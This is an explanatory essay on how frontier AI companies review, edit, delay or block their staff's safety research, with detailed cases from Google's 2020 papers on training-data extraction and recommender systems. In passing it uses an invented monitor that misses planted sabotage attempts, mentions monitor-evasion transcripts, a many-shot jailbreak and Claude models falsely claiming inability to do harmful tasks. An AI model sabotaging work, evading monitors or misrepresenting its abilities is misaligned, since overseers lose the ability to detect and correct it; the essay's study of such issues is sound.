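# How AI companies review and limit the safety research their staff publish

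## What is publication review, and what evidence is there about it?

Publication review is the internal approval that a company's staff need before publishing a text. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that scientists in the technology industry generally need such approval and work under extensive confidentiality agreements. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general AI models. Their reviews can cover two broad kinds of work. Safety research is work on how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. Capabilities research makes models more powerful or cheaper to build.

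Few people object to publication review itself. AI findings can contribute to catastrophic risk, which is one reason *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, describes a responsible publication policy as a priority for AI labs and as hard to design. But a reviewer who can block instructions for misuse can also tone down an embarrassing result, and readers of the finished paper usually can't tell whether either has happened. This matters to outsiders because much of the safety literature they build on comes from companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI between 2020 and March 2025, with an average of 78 citations each. Corporate dominance, measured by total citations, is even greater in work on safety and reliability.

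### The documents

Companies review several kinds of text, and review serves a somewhat different purpose for each. The most familiar kind is the research paper, which reports one piece of work to other scientists. In December 2020, Google researchers published a paper showing that an AI system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Reuters described the paper and its long review in a story that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020).

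A system card is the document a company publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 compares the model with the earlier o3 and reports how well it avoids producing content that OpenAI's policies forbid. In a risk report, a company argues how dangerous it believes its models are and gives the supporting evidence. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models is an early example. A technical safety overview, the longest of the three, describes the risks a company sees and its research approach to them. Google DeepMind's is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah, its head of AGI safety and alignment, posted in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

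The most important difference between documents, for review, is whether the text is the researchers' statement or the company's. A research paper carries its authors' names, and readers take it as their view. A system card or risk report is the company's statement, even when one employee does much of the work. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, had led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Legal and communications staff may contribute to such reports from the first outline, and there may never be a draft that is the researchers' own. It is therefore easier for outsiders to learn what review changed in a paper than in a company report.

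### A paper's way through the company

Suppose a researcher has built a monitor, a second AI system that watches an AI agent for signs of sabotage. The researcher plants 100 sabotage attempts, and the monitor misses 14. The review process described below for the write-up combines accounts of more than one company. No public source shows any single company following the whole process.

The researcher's manager reads the draft first and asks the usual scientific questions, such as whether 100 attempts are enough, whether the attempts were realistic, and whether the team wants to stand behind the result. Intellectual property staff then check for trade secrets, such as a description of how the company trains the monitor. Lawyers look for sentences that a plaintiff or a regulator could quote against the company. If the draft mentions that the monitor already guards a product, for example, the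 14 misses could look like an admission that the product's safeguard is flawed.

Communications staff check the draft's tone and consider what headlines it might produce, such as "AI company's watchdog misses one in seven". Policy staff, who deal with governments, compare the draft with what the company has told legislators and the public. Shah, speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, described Google as "paranoid" about saying it is doing something, because it asks whether it is ready to keep doing it. He was talking about public commitments, not research papers, but readers can easily take a paper that describes a safeguard as a promise to keep it. Security staff ask whether printing the 14 successful attempts in full would teach someone how to repeat them. If the flaw also affects another company's product, they may want coordinated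 disclosure, which means telling that company first and giving it time to fix the flaw.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Reuters documented the trade-secret check at Google and a further round of review in 2020 that involved legal, policy and public relations staff. It also described a senior manager reviewing a paper shortly before publication. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about one of OpenAI's models (METR, 2026). The evidence for the security step is weakest, because the step is only inferred. In the same interview, Shah called much of the information from tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons hazardous to share, so someone probably checks papers for it.

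Reviewers and authors go back and forth over questions and changes, and a change that satisfies the lawyers may upset the scientists. One Google employee called the process for the paper on reproduced training data a "long-haul", and it took more than 100 email exchanges between researchers and reviewers.

Reviewers can do four things with the monitor paper. They may clear it as it stands. They may have it edited, by asking for changes or by making approval depend on them. If the company keeps a fuller version and removes passages only from the public one, the edit is a redaction. They may delay it, either case by case or under an embargo, a fixed waiting period before a finished paper may appear. Or they may block it. There is little difference between delaying and blocking in a field that moves this fast, since a study of a monitor that the company has since replaced may find few readers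 a year later. An author may also tire of the exchange and withdraw the paper, which looks like a free choice to outsiders.

Review can also affect research before a paper is submitted, and this effect leaves almost no trace. A researcher who expects trouble may drop the topic, or write the first draft so that it will pass. Google's 2020 procedure explicitly asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a more serious allegation from outside frontier AI. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support a claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also reported that Meta's lawyers, citing regulatory concerns, had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children using virtual-reality devices. (Meta has responded to a related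 charge that it deleted evidence by saying that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.) If the lawyers did give that advice, comparing drafts would not reveal it, because there would be no draft to compare.

### Candor and completeness

Review can make a text less candid or less complete, and discussions of the subject tend to conflate the two problems. Candor is how accurately a text reflects what its authors believe, including how strongly they believe it. Completeness is how fully it covers the findings that would matter to a reader's judgment.

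A reviewer's edit can harm a paper's candor without harming its completeness. In an invented example, the monitor paper says, "The monitor missed 14 of 100 sabotage attempts, and we do not think anyone should rely on it." If a reviewer changed the second half to "which suggests useful directions for future work," every finding would still be there, and a careful reader could still work out that the monitor is poor, but the authors' opinion of it would be gone. If the reviewer instead changed only the first half, to "The monitor missed some sabotage attempts," the authors' opinion would remain unchanged, but readers could no longer check it or compare this monitor with another.

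A paper lacks candor if it states its claims more strongly or more weakly than its authors hold them. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, complained in *Career Update* (2025) about both the "puff" of a press release and the hedging of a legal brief in scientific papers. A paper reviewed by both communications and legal staff could plausibly have both problems.

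A report can leave out important information even if none of its sentences are false or softened. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that a company needs to report how a model behaves both before and after it adds safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. A system card that covers only the model's behavior with safeguards may therefore omit what a regulator most needs to know.

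Not every cut makes a report less candid, though. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that it had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. If so, the redactions left the report as candid as before, and made it less complete only to the extent that readers needed the missing material to judge the conclusions. Only someone who has seen that material can say how much they needed it.

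Lack of candor and lack of completeness also require different evidence. Whether a text is candid depends on what its authors believed, so their testimony is the best evidence. Showing that a text is incomplete usually requires internal records of what else the company had found.

### Ranking the evidence

Evidence about publication review varies in strength. One sensible way to rank it is by how directly it shows what changed in the text and how well an outsider can check it.

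Drafts and internal messages are the strongest evidence because they let readers compare the text before and after review, sometimes alongside the reviewer's request. Reuters had such material from Google, including internal web pages, a draft and correspondence, and the edits it documented are still among the clearest on record. But these documents show what changed more often than why. One of the published papers omitted credit to the Google researchers involved, and Reuters could not determine the reason. People who leak documents also choose which ones to leak.

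Signed first-hand accounts come next. Their writers were there and have reputations to lose. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and later advised its leadership on readiness for AGI, wrote on leaving in 2024 that the company's publishing constraints had become too much. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* also calls some constraints reasonable in industry and mentions that Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. This balance makes the account more trustworthy than a plain grievance. But it names no paper that OpenAI stopped, and Carlini deliberately kept the details of the dispute with DeepMind's leadership private. Such accounts establish that a well-placed person found review a serious burden, but they rarely let anyone examine a particular decision.

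A signed account may also be about something other than publication review. Robinson's resignation drew attention because of those 12 safety reports, but according to The News International, the complaint was about OpenAI's culture and its rush from launch to launch. That is relevant to how much care goes into a system card, but it isn't evidence that a reviewer altered one.

Anonymous accounts in the press are weaker evidence, because readers cannot judge the source's position or motives and have to trust that the reporter did. An account is more credible when several sources support it. Eight current and former employees described Google's extra round of review to Reuters, so its existence is close to settled. Only one source said that reviewers had asked for a softer reference to mistakes by Google Translate. That claim is credible, but the draft itself would be stronger evidence.

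External evaluators, organizations outside a company that test its models or check its safety claims, sometimes publish the terms they worked under. These statements can be unusually exact. In a note on its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. These statements rank fourth because they describe a company's dealings with outsiders, whose position differs from that of its own staff, and because METR's description of the review was part of the post that OpenAI had to approve.

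The last kind of evidence is inference from published texts. Anyone can do it, and it covers far more than the leaks do, but it almost never isolates review as the cause. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* finds some evidence that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. Stricter review would produce that pattern, but so would moving researchers onto products or deciding to write fewer papers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that Microsoft never published a report on the 2023 episode in which its Bing Chat assistant "went off the rails". Outsiders can't tell from this whether someone stopped a report or nobody wrote one.

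### Two gaps

All five grades are limited by the fact that companies do not publish logs of their reviews. At Google, for example, Reuters found at least three instances in 2020 in which the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president at Google, said that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. These figures can't be used to calculate how often review altered papers, because the three are only the cases that sources happened to show to reporters, and the 200 leave out every paper that Google blocked or that nobody dared to begin. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly argue that, without internal records, outsiders can hardly ever detect selective publication, the practice of releasing some results more readily than others because of what they show.

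The other gap is in who writes about review. People whose papers are approved within a week have little reason to write about it, so the signed accounts come disproportionately from people who ran into trouble, often as they were leaving. This probably makes review look worse than it is for the typical paper. But other people who ran into trouble kept quiet, which biases the evidence in the opposite direction. In October 2026, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said that their firing would make others afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded to that claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The dispute was about sharing information, not a paper under review, but staff who fear for their jobs are unlikely to write candidly about either. A long list of publications can also mislead. Carlini had one, but warned readers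 that the papers existed only because of a willingness to force them through, "regardless of what the rules say".

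## Which review rules are known, and what reasons do companies give?

Outsiders know more about Google's review rules than about any other frontier AI company's, largely because Google staff have shown reporters internal web pages and emails. For other companies, outsiders rely mostly on short statements of principle, which rarely specify who approves a paper or on what grounds.

### Google's rules, 2020 to 2026

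In 2020, Google added a round of review for "sensitive topics" to its standard check for trade secrets. Three employees said it began in June. The list of topics, part of which appears in Insurance Journal, had dozens of entries. Some were uses of AI that can hurt people, such as face analysis and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Others were politically delicate, including China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19. The list also covered whole lines of business, such as insurance, home security, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend web content, as well as studies of bias in Google's own services. That last entry stands out because it depends on whose product a finding concerns rather than how dangerous the finding is.

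Google explained on an internal page that even "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reputation was therefore one of its official reasons for the review.

Google promised to change its research review in February 2021, after the acrimonious departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* describes a recording of a staff meeting where Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and help scientists through review. She said Google would introduce it by the end of June and most papers would need no extra vetting. Jeff Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research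 director, to clarify the rules.

Two years later the main concern had become competition. In early 2023 Dean told Google's researchers that the company would share papers only after it had turned the work into products, according to a Washington Post story excerpted on Slashdot. Dean explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, one of which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* gives a looser version of the rule, in which Google publishes once it has had the opportunity to use the findings in products. The difference could matter a great deal for safety research. Under the strict version, Google might never publish a finding that a monitor misses one sabotage attempt in seven, because companies don't turn findings like that into products.

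The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also tightened its review rules. The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to material that the company considered "strategic", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who complained about stricter vetting and added bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind did not deny the changes and defended them, saying that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

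Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves the release of models. That decision is separate from whether a paper about a model's flaws can be published.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research over time, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Consistent with the second prediction, OpenAI said in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that it wanted every AGI developer to use the best available alignment techniques, meaning methods for making AI systems do what people intend. These principles don't specify who decides whether a given paper is a security concern. Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's more detailed internal rules.

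OpenAI has also denied suppressing research. In late 2025, after a departing researcher complained about its handling of economic research, a spokesperson replied that the company had expanded that work since hiring its first chief economist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The reply doesn't rule out suppression, because a company can expand a research program and still hold back some of its results. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January protects employees who raise issues about safety, the law or company policy. A researcher whose paper was blocked might be able to use it to complain, but it is not a rule for approving papers.

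Anthropic generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). When asked where the company draws the line, co-founder Chris Olah said it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish. Safety papers are therefore not guaranteed publication. Olah said the company weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating AI, and has a formal review for information that could be dangerous to spread. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what passes.

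Carlini, who joined Anthropic in 2025, described the same division as a researcher. Carlini understood that Anthropic kept its work on training models and building products private but published safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. Carlini formed this impression from more than twenty hours of conversations with staff, and wrote about it before going through Anthropic's review. Carlini also admitted to having received some special treatment and did not know whether another researcher would get the same assurances.

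The known change at Meta is at FAIR, its long-standing fundamental AI research group. In autumn 2025 The Information reported, citing six people, that FAIR's projects now needed stricter internal review before release. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, some staff saw this as a limit on their scientific freedom, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, considered stepping down. heise online's *FAIR* reports that Meta wanted its scientists to spend more time on products and less on publishing, since other companies could benefit from what they published. A Meta spokesperson said, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing." Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can add a round of review without blocking publication.

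### Channels with lighter review

Some safety research reaches the public without becoming a formal paper. OpenAI opened an alignment research blog in December 2025. Its first post, *Hello World*, compares the blog to a lab notebook for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", and says its contents would not otherwise have been published. In *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the alignment team, speaking personally, said that much of the company's safety research was too short or informal for the main blog and had no other outlet. The researcher hoped the new blog would be a "lower-friction home" for it.

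Lower friction could mean lighter review by lawyers and communications staff, or just less time spent polishing. *Hello World* promises rigor and technical soundness but doesn't mention any approval steps.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has a similar purpose. A note at the foot of the page describes it as a place for research notes and early findings that don't warrant full publication, and does not mention internal checks. The blog listed 19 items for the first seven months of 2026. One of them, SLEIGHT-Bench, is a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in leading AI monitors, so it resembles the invented monitor paper. But the blog also lists Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, a formal statement by the company, so readers can't assume that everything on it went through a light review.

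Google DeepMind's safety researchers mostly post informal work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that many safety researchers read. One of them, replying to the suggestion that DeepMind copy OpenAI's blog, argued that a separate website mainly attaches the company's brand to a post. Posting on the forums may also allow more candor, if reviewers worry less about text that does not look like a company announcement. The team also writes on its own Substack, where Farquhar and Shah (2026) concede in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their focus on future systems has probably made the team late to useful work on present ones. A communications reviewer might have cut that sentence from a formal report, but Farquhar and Shah do not explain how Google checks such posts, so its publication is only weak evidence of a lighter review.

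### What each reason can justify

Companies' reasons for review are mostly reasonable for some passages and poor for others. The invented paper about a monitor that misses 14 of 100 planted sabotage attempts is a convenient way to test those reasons.

Protecting trade secrets is a much stronger reason to remove methods from a paper than to remove results. A competitor could copy the way the company trained its monitor if the paper described it, but could do very little with the number of cases the monitor missed. Without the description, other scientists can't repeat the work, but they can still learn that the monitor is unreliable.

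Competition is a broader reason than trade secrecy, and it is a persuasive one for capabilities research. Dean had a point about the transformer, and Xataka On reports that a current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times the company would hardly release that paper today. A six-month embargo on such a paper protects a head start, and the public still gets the paper. But former DeepMind staff also said the company was reluctant to publish comparisons that make Gemini, Google's main AI model, look worse than its rivals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists such comparisons among the papers the company blocked entirely. Blocking them seems to protect no head start, because a rival can run both models and make the comparison itself.

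Coordinated disclosure can justify a delay but almost never a deletion. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking* described a way to bypass the safeguards of most large language models, including Anthropic's own and those of many competitors. Other companies need a warning before such a flaw is published, but once they have had time to respond, the reason for delay no longer applies. Many weaknesses in language models have no clean fix, so a company that waits for one may wait forever. The obvious remedy is to agree on a deadline at the start. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Coordinated disclosure might justify a delay in that case, but only if someone told OpenAI about the weaknesses.

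The case for secrecy is strongest when publication would help someone cause serious harm. Shah considers the details of weapons tests hazardous to share, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he doubted that many external evaluators could protect them as well as Google can. If a company finds that its model gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen, it should withhold the questions, the answers and the steps the model filled in. It can still report that the model crossed a danger threshold, how experts reached that judgment and what the company did about it. Similarly, the monitor paper might have to omit some of the 14 successful attempts, but it can still include the number.

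Occasionally, describing a finding is enough to show people how to carry out the attack. If a safeguard fails whenever a user types the request backwards, a one-sentence summary tells readers how to bypass it. Even then, the company has a reason to delay publication until it has fixed the safeguard, but a much weaker reason to keep the failure secret afterwards.

Legal exposure is harder to assess, because the company's interest and the reader's often conflict. A lawyer can fairly ask engineers not to write that their employer broke the law, since engineers aren't well placed to judge that. Google defended its edits to the paper on reproduced training data on roughly this ground when it told Reuters that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. According to an internal email by Carlini, the lawyers struck words including "breach", and "concerns" was changed to "considerations".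 Google's reason could justify the first edit, but it can't explain the second, since neither "concerns" nor "considerations" is a legal term. The facts that expose a company to lawsuits are often the ones its customers most need. For example, a company might want to leave out the monitor's 14 misses because of legal exposure, but customers of a product that the monitor guards would want to know about them.

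Any journal would accept scientific quality as a reason for changes. A reviewer can ask for more than 100 attempts, or strike a claim that no monitor could do better. But a company may apply this standard more strictly to papers it finds unwelcome. Dean criticized a paper by Gebru, on harms from AI that mimics human language, for dwelling on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. If Dean was right, adding a paragraph on those efforts would have fixed the problem. Gebru said Google instead ordered the authors not to publish, then fired her for questioning the order. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Mitchell told Reuters that stopping papers for reasons that high-quality peer review would not accept amounts to "censorship". One way to test whether Google applied the standard evenly would be to check whether it also held up papers praising its technology until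 they discussed the harms.

Reputation is the weakest of the reasons, even though Google listed it openly. It can justify correcting a false statement about the company or adding a note that the authors speak for themselves, but not removing a true result. A company might reply that it pays for the research, and that managers will stop funding scientists who regularly embarrass them, which would leave the public knowing even less. This argument has some merit, but a company that edits papers to protect its reputation should not present them as a full account of its findings.

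Companies do publish some embarrassing results. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models sometimes claimed to be unable to do a harmful task that they could do, instead of refusing. This counts in the company's favor, but only weakly. Anthropic presents itself as safety-minded, so publishing flaws may help its reputation more than hurt it, and readers can't tell from the published flaws how many others it withheld.

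A reviewer can also give an acceptable reason for a cut while having a different motive. Someone who wants to cut the 14 misses to avoid bad headlines could call them a security risk. Authors can guard against this by asking whether a smaller cut would address the stated concern. If removing the transcripts would deal with the security risk, security doesn't justify removing the number of misses as well.

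### Where safety and capabilities overlap

A policy of publishing safety research and withholding capabilities research only works if reviewers can tell the two apart, and often they can't. Anthropic uses a middle category, "alignment capabilities", for new ways of training AI systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model much better at following instructions. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and argues that it was, partly because later safety techniques built on it. That seems right, but RLHF also made AI products more valuable, so it's still unclear whether a company that wants to avoid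 accelerating AI should have published it.

Research that only studies models can also help people build them. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, partly to detect deception. In 2023 a Stanford group introduced Hyena, a design meant to handle much longer texts with far less computation, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic described on its alignment blog how AI agents had outperformed human researchers on an open safety problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas and ran experiments, and a working method for automating research in this way would also interest anyone who wants to develop AI faster.

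Shah said in the 80,000 Hours interview that one common position favors keeping algorithmic advances secret so that they don't spread, though Shah was fairly uncertain about it. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep these advances secret, so when one withholds a paper that mixes safety and capabilities, outsiders can't infer its motive from the decision. Weighing each paper separately, as Olah described, is probably the best way to handle mixed cases, but it gives reviewers the most discretion where their employer has the most money at stake.

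It sometimes helps to publish only part of a paper. The company could publish the cases its monitor missed and the kinds of sabotage involved, but withhold the training recipe. This doesn't work when the recipe is itself the contribution to safety, as it was with RLHF. If OpenAI wants every AGI developer to use the best alignment techniques, someone has to explain those techniques to the other developers.

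## What have company reviewers been shown to change?

The best evidence of what company reviewers change comes from three papers Google researchers worked on in 2020: one about systems that recommend content, one about language models that repeat their training data, and one about understanding a foreign language. In the first Reuters story about the papers, Dave and Dastin reported that four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of the harm technology might do.

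*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a language model would repeat passages from its training data word for word. The researchers had GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already released, generate 600,000 short passages, then ranked them by several measures meant to detect memorization. One measure picked out text that GPT-2 rated as highly probable but that an ordinary file-compression program could not compress well, which suggests that the model had seen that exact text before. The researchers checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked passages by searching the web, and OpenAI compared them with the original training data. These checks identified 604 memorized passages. Many were harmless, such as software licenses, but one gave a person's name, address, phone number and email address. Larger versions of GPT-2 memorized more, and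 the researchers warned that the attack would work on any language model, including those that companies train on private data.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell surveyed how companies had adjusted the systems that choose what people see on social media, video sites and online stores. Typically, a company picks out an unwanted kind of content, such as clickbait, collects examples that people have labeled, and trains a model to push similar items down the rankings. They objected that this approach deals with problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread, and wanted users to have more say from the start.

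In these papers and a few others, Google's reviewers softened wording, deleted findings, removed product names or tried to stop publication. Some of these actions are much easier for outsiders to notice than others.

### Softer wording

In an email that Reuters saw, Carlini told hundreds of colleagues on February 8, 2021, that the legal department's changes to the training-data paper were "deeply insidious". Besides the change from "concerns" to "considerations" and the removal of "breach", Carlini listed another "negative-to-neutral" swap, from "dangers" to "risks". Carlini said the lawyers had also made the authors delete the word "sensitive", references to Google's technology, and the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted text. Carlini thought company lawyers were acting like Big Brother when they made academics replace a word like "worrying" with something nicer.

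Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said it had no issue with the topics. It said it was correcting inaccurate legal terms. That could account for "sensitive", which in privacy law often means a special category of data that includes health and religion but not phone numbers, but it doesn't account for "dangers" or "concerns". Google's research managers also seem to have accepted that the company had a problem handling criticism of itself. At a staff meeting later that month, Zoubin Ghahramani told researchers that they all needed to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

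The published paper makes Carlini's account harder to interpret. The first public version, from December 14, 2020, already used both "sensitive" and "dangers" and named Gmail, whose autocomplete model learned from users' private messages. Perhaps the lawyers objected to particular sentences, not to every use of the words. Perhaps the researchers got some words restored in the more than 100 emails they exchanged with reviewers. The reviewers had done much of their work before that version appeared, so comparing the public versions can't show which explanation is right.

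A day after that version appeared, Carlini (2020) explained the attack on Google's research blog, in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*. The title includes the lawyers' preferred word, "considerations", although "privacy considerations" is also an ordinary phrase. In the post, Carlini wrote about "sensitive data" and said that leaks might be "a concern" for all large language models, so Google evidently hadn't banned "sensitive" or "concern" outright.

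One word appears to have been restored after review. In the December abstract, the sentence reporting that larger models are more vulnerable begins "For example". In the revised version from 2021, it begins "Worryingly". Carlini's email had complained about lawyers changing "worrying", but the revision doesn't prove that the word was restored, because authors also sharpen their abstracts for ordinary reasons.

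It is easy to read too much into differences between texts. In the blog post, Carlini reported that the largest GPT-2 model memorized ten times as much as the smallest in one experiment, while the revised paper gives a figure of more than 18 times. There is no sign that reviewers caused this difference, though someone looking for censorship could take the lower number for a softened claim.

Reviewers changed the paper on recommendations more substantially. Shortly before it appeared in the summer of 2020, a senior Google manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft that Reuters saw mentioned "concerns" that recommendation systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and too little diversity of content, and can lead to political polarization. According to Dave and Dastin, the published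 version instead says that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

That description of the final text is not quite right, and it makes the change look more complete than it was. Stray and colleagues wrote that earlier work had argued for giving recommendation systems additional objectives, including accurate information, fairness, diversity, and reducing addiction and polarization. They did not claim that the systems already achieve these. Still, the draft presented disinformation and unfairness as harms the technology can cause, whereas the published paper presents their opposites as goals a designer might adopt, so readers have to infer the harms from the goals.

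A good deal of criticism also stayed in the paper after the request for a positive tone. The authors called it "troubling" that current practice favors the moral views of the people who design the systems. They wrote that the recommenders with the most troubling side effects often have endlessly scrolling feeds or autoplay. These complaints may have stayed in partly because they were about the industry as a whole.

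A smaller example is the translation paper, in which the reference to Google Translate's mistakes was softened. The published version says in one sentence that the authors used Google Translate and in another that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations". Readers have to connect the two sentences to learn that Google's product made the errors.

Readers can almost never detect this kind of edit from the published text alone. Any careful author might choose the word "risks", and a list of goals is a normal way to begin a paper. A second public version can provide a hint, as "Worryingly" does, but confirming what happened requires a draft or an author willing to talk.

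### Deleted findings

A draft of the training-data paper described how leaked text could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, according to a person familiar with the matter. Its authors removed those legal risks after Google's reviews. Carlini's email described a more serious change, the deletion of the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content. Google's complaint about inaccurate legal terms could justify cutting a claim that a model had infringed copyright, but not the observation that it had reproduced part of a copyrighted work, which anyone can check by comparing the two texts.

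None of the language about copyright infringement or European privacy law returned in the revised version, but some of the underlying evidence had been in the paper all along. Carlini and colleagues reported 31 passages of memorized computer code and extended one into an entire file of 1,450 lines. They added that the model almost never reproduced the original authorship notices or terms of use with the code. They never state the copyright problem, but a reader who knows about software licensing will see it immediately.

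The paper's introduction contains another trace. It quotes what it calls the prevailing wisdom, that any copying of a given work is likely to be "at most, *de minimis*", a legal phrase for an amount too small to matter. The quotation comes from a comment on intellectual property and AI that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote for the US patent office. The paper therefore contradicted a factual premise of an argument about copyright, but only a reader who checked the reference would know.

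The paper does not include the page from a Harry Potter novel that Reuters mentioned, and it's unclear whether the draft ever did. Four co-authors who did not work at Google described the page that same month on UC Berkeley's AI research blog, where they also discussed copyright and privacy law. Authors outside Google were free to publish material that Google's lawyers did not want in the paper. If all the authors had worked for Google, the public might have had to rely on the leak.

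In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) described copyright as a side issue and explained that the research was about privacy, so the team looked for personal information and not for art or literature. This makes the deleted finding look less central to the paper than the 2021 email might suggest. It also means that, even without the cuts, the paper would have been fairly weak evidence about how often models copy creative work. But the essay also helps explain why a Google lawyer might have worried. Carlini wrote it because lawyers in copyright cases against AI companies kept citing the memorization papers, some to show that the models infringe copyright and some to show that they don't. A company training its own language models had an interest in keeping the subject out of a paper with its name on it.

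In October 2025, a judge in the District of Columbia found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about social media's harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's legal exposure. The judge was deciding whether Meta could keep certain messages between its lawyers and researchers confidential. Such messages are normally privileged, but the judge applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta disputed the District's account. The ruling settled a question about evidence, not the District's whole case, and it doesn't show that Meta's lawyers treat AI safety papers the same way. But a judge who has examined the messages is better placed than most outsiders to say what the lawyers advised. No court has made a comparable finding about Google's edits, for which the public has only Carlini's summary and Google's denial.

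Outsiders can sometimes suspect that a finding is missing. A specialist reading the training-data paper in 2020 might well have wondered why a study of word-for-word copying contained so little about copyright. But authors often leave out interesting subjects for lack of space or because they plan to write about them later, so without documents, such a suspicion is weak evidence that company reviewers removed something.

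### Missing products and missing authors

The draft on recommendations mentioned YouTube, which Google owns. After the manager's comments, one of the researchers told reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". The text of the published paper never mentions YouTube, but it discusses Facebook, Twitter, Spotify, Yahoo, Flipboard and several other companies by name.

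This is the one kind of edit that an attentive outsider could have noticed straight away, because a survey of large commercial recommendation systems is obviously incomplete without YouTube, especially when the authors single out autoplay as a feature of the most troubling systems. The removal was also not completely thorough. The authors still described a model for detecting toxic comments by Jigsaw, which belongs to the same corporate group as Google, and cited a 2019 paper by Google engineers about choosing which video to recommend next. Anyone who looked up that paper would have found that it was about YouTube.

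Removing only one company's products also distorts the comparison between companies. For example, Stray and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had changed its systems to encourage "meaningful social interactions" but had published no information about the outcome. That criticism is fair, but readers can't tell from the paper whether it also applied to YouTube, because the paper names Google's competitors but not Google's own video site.

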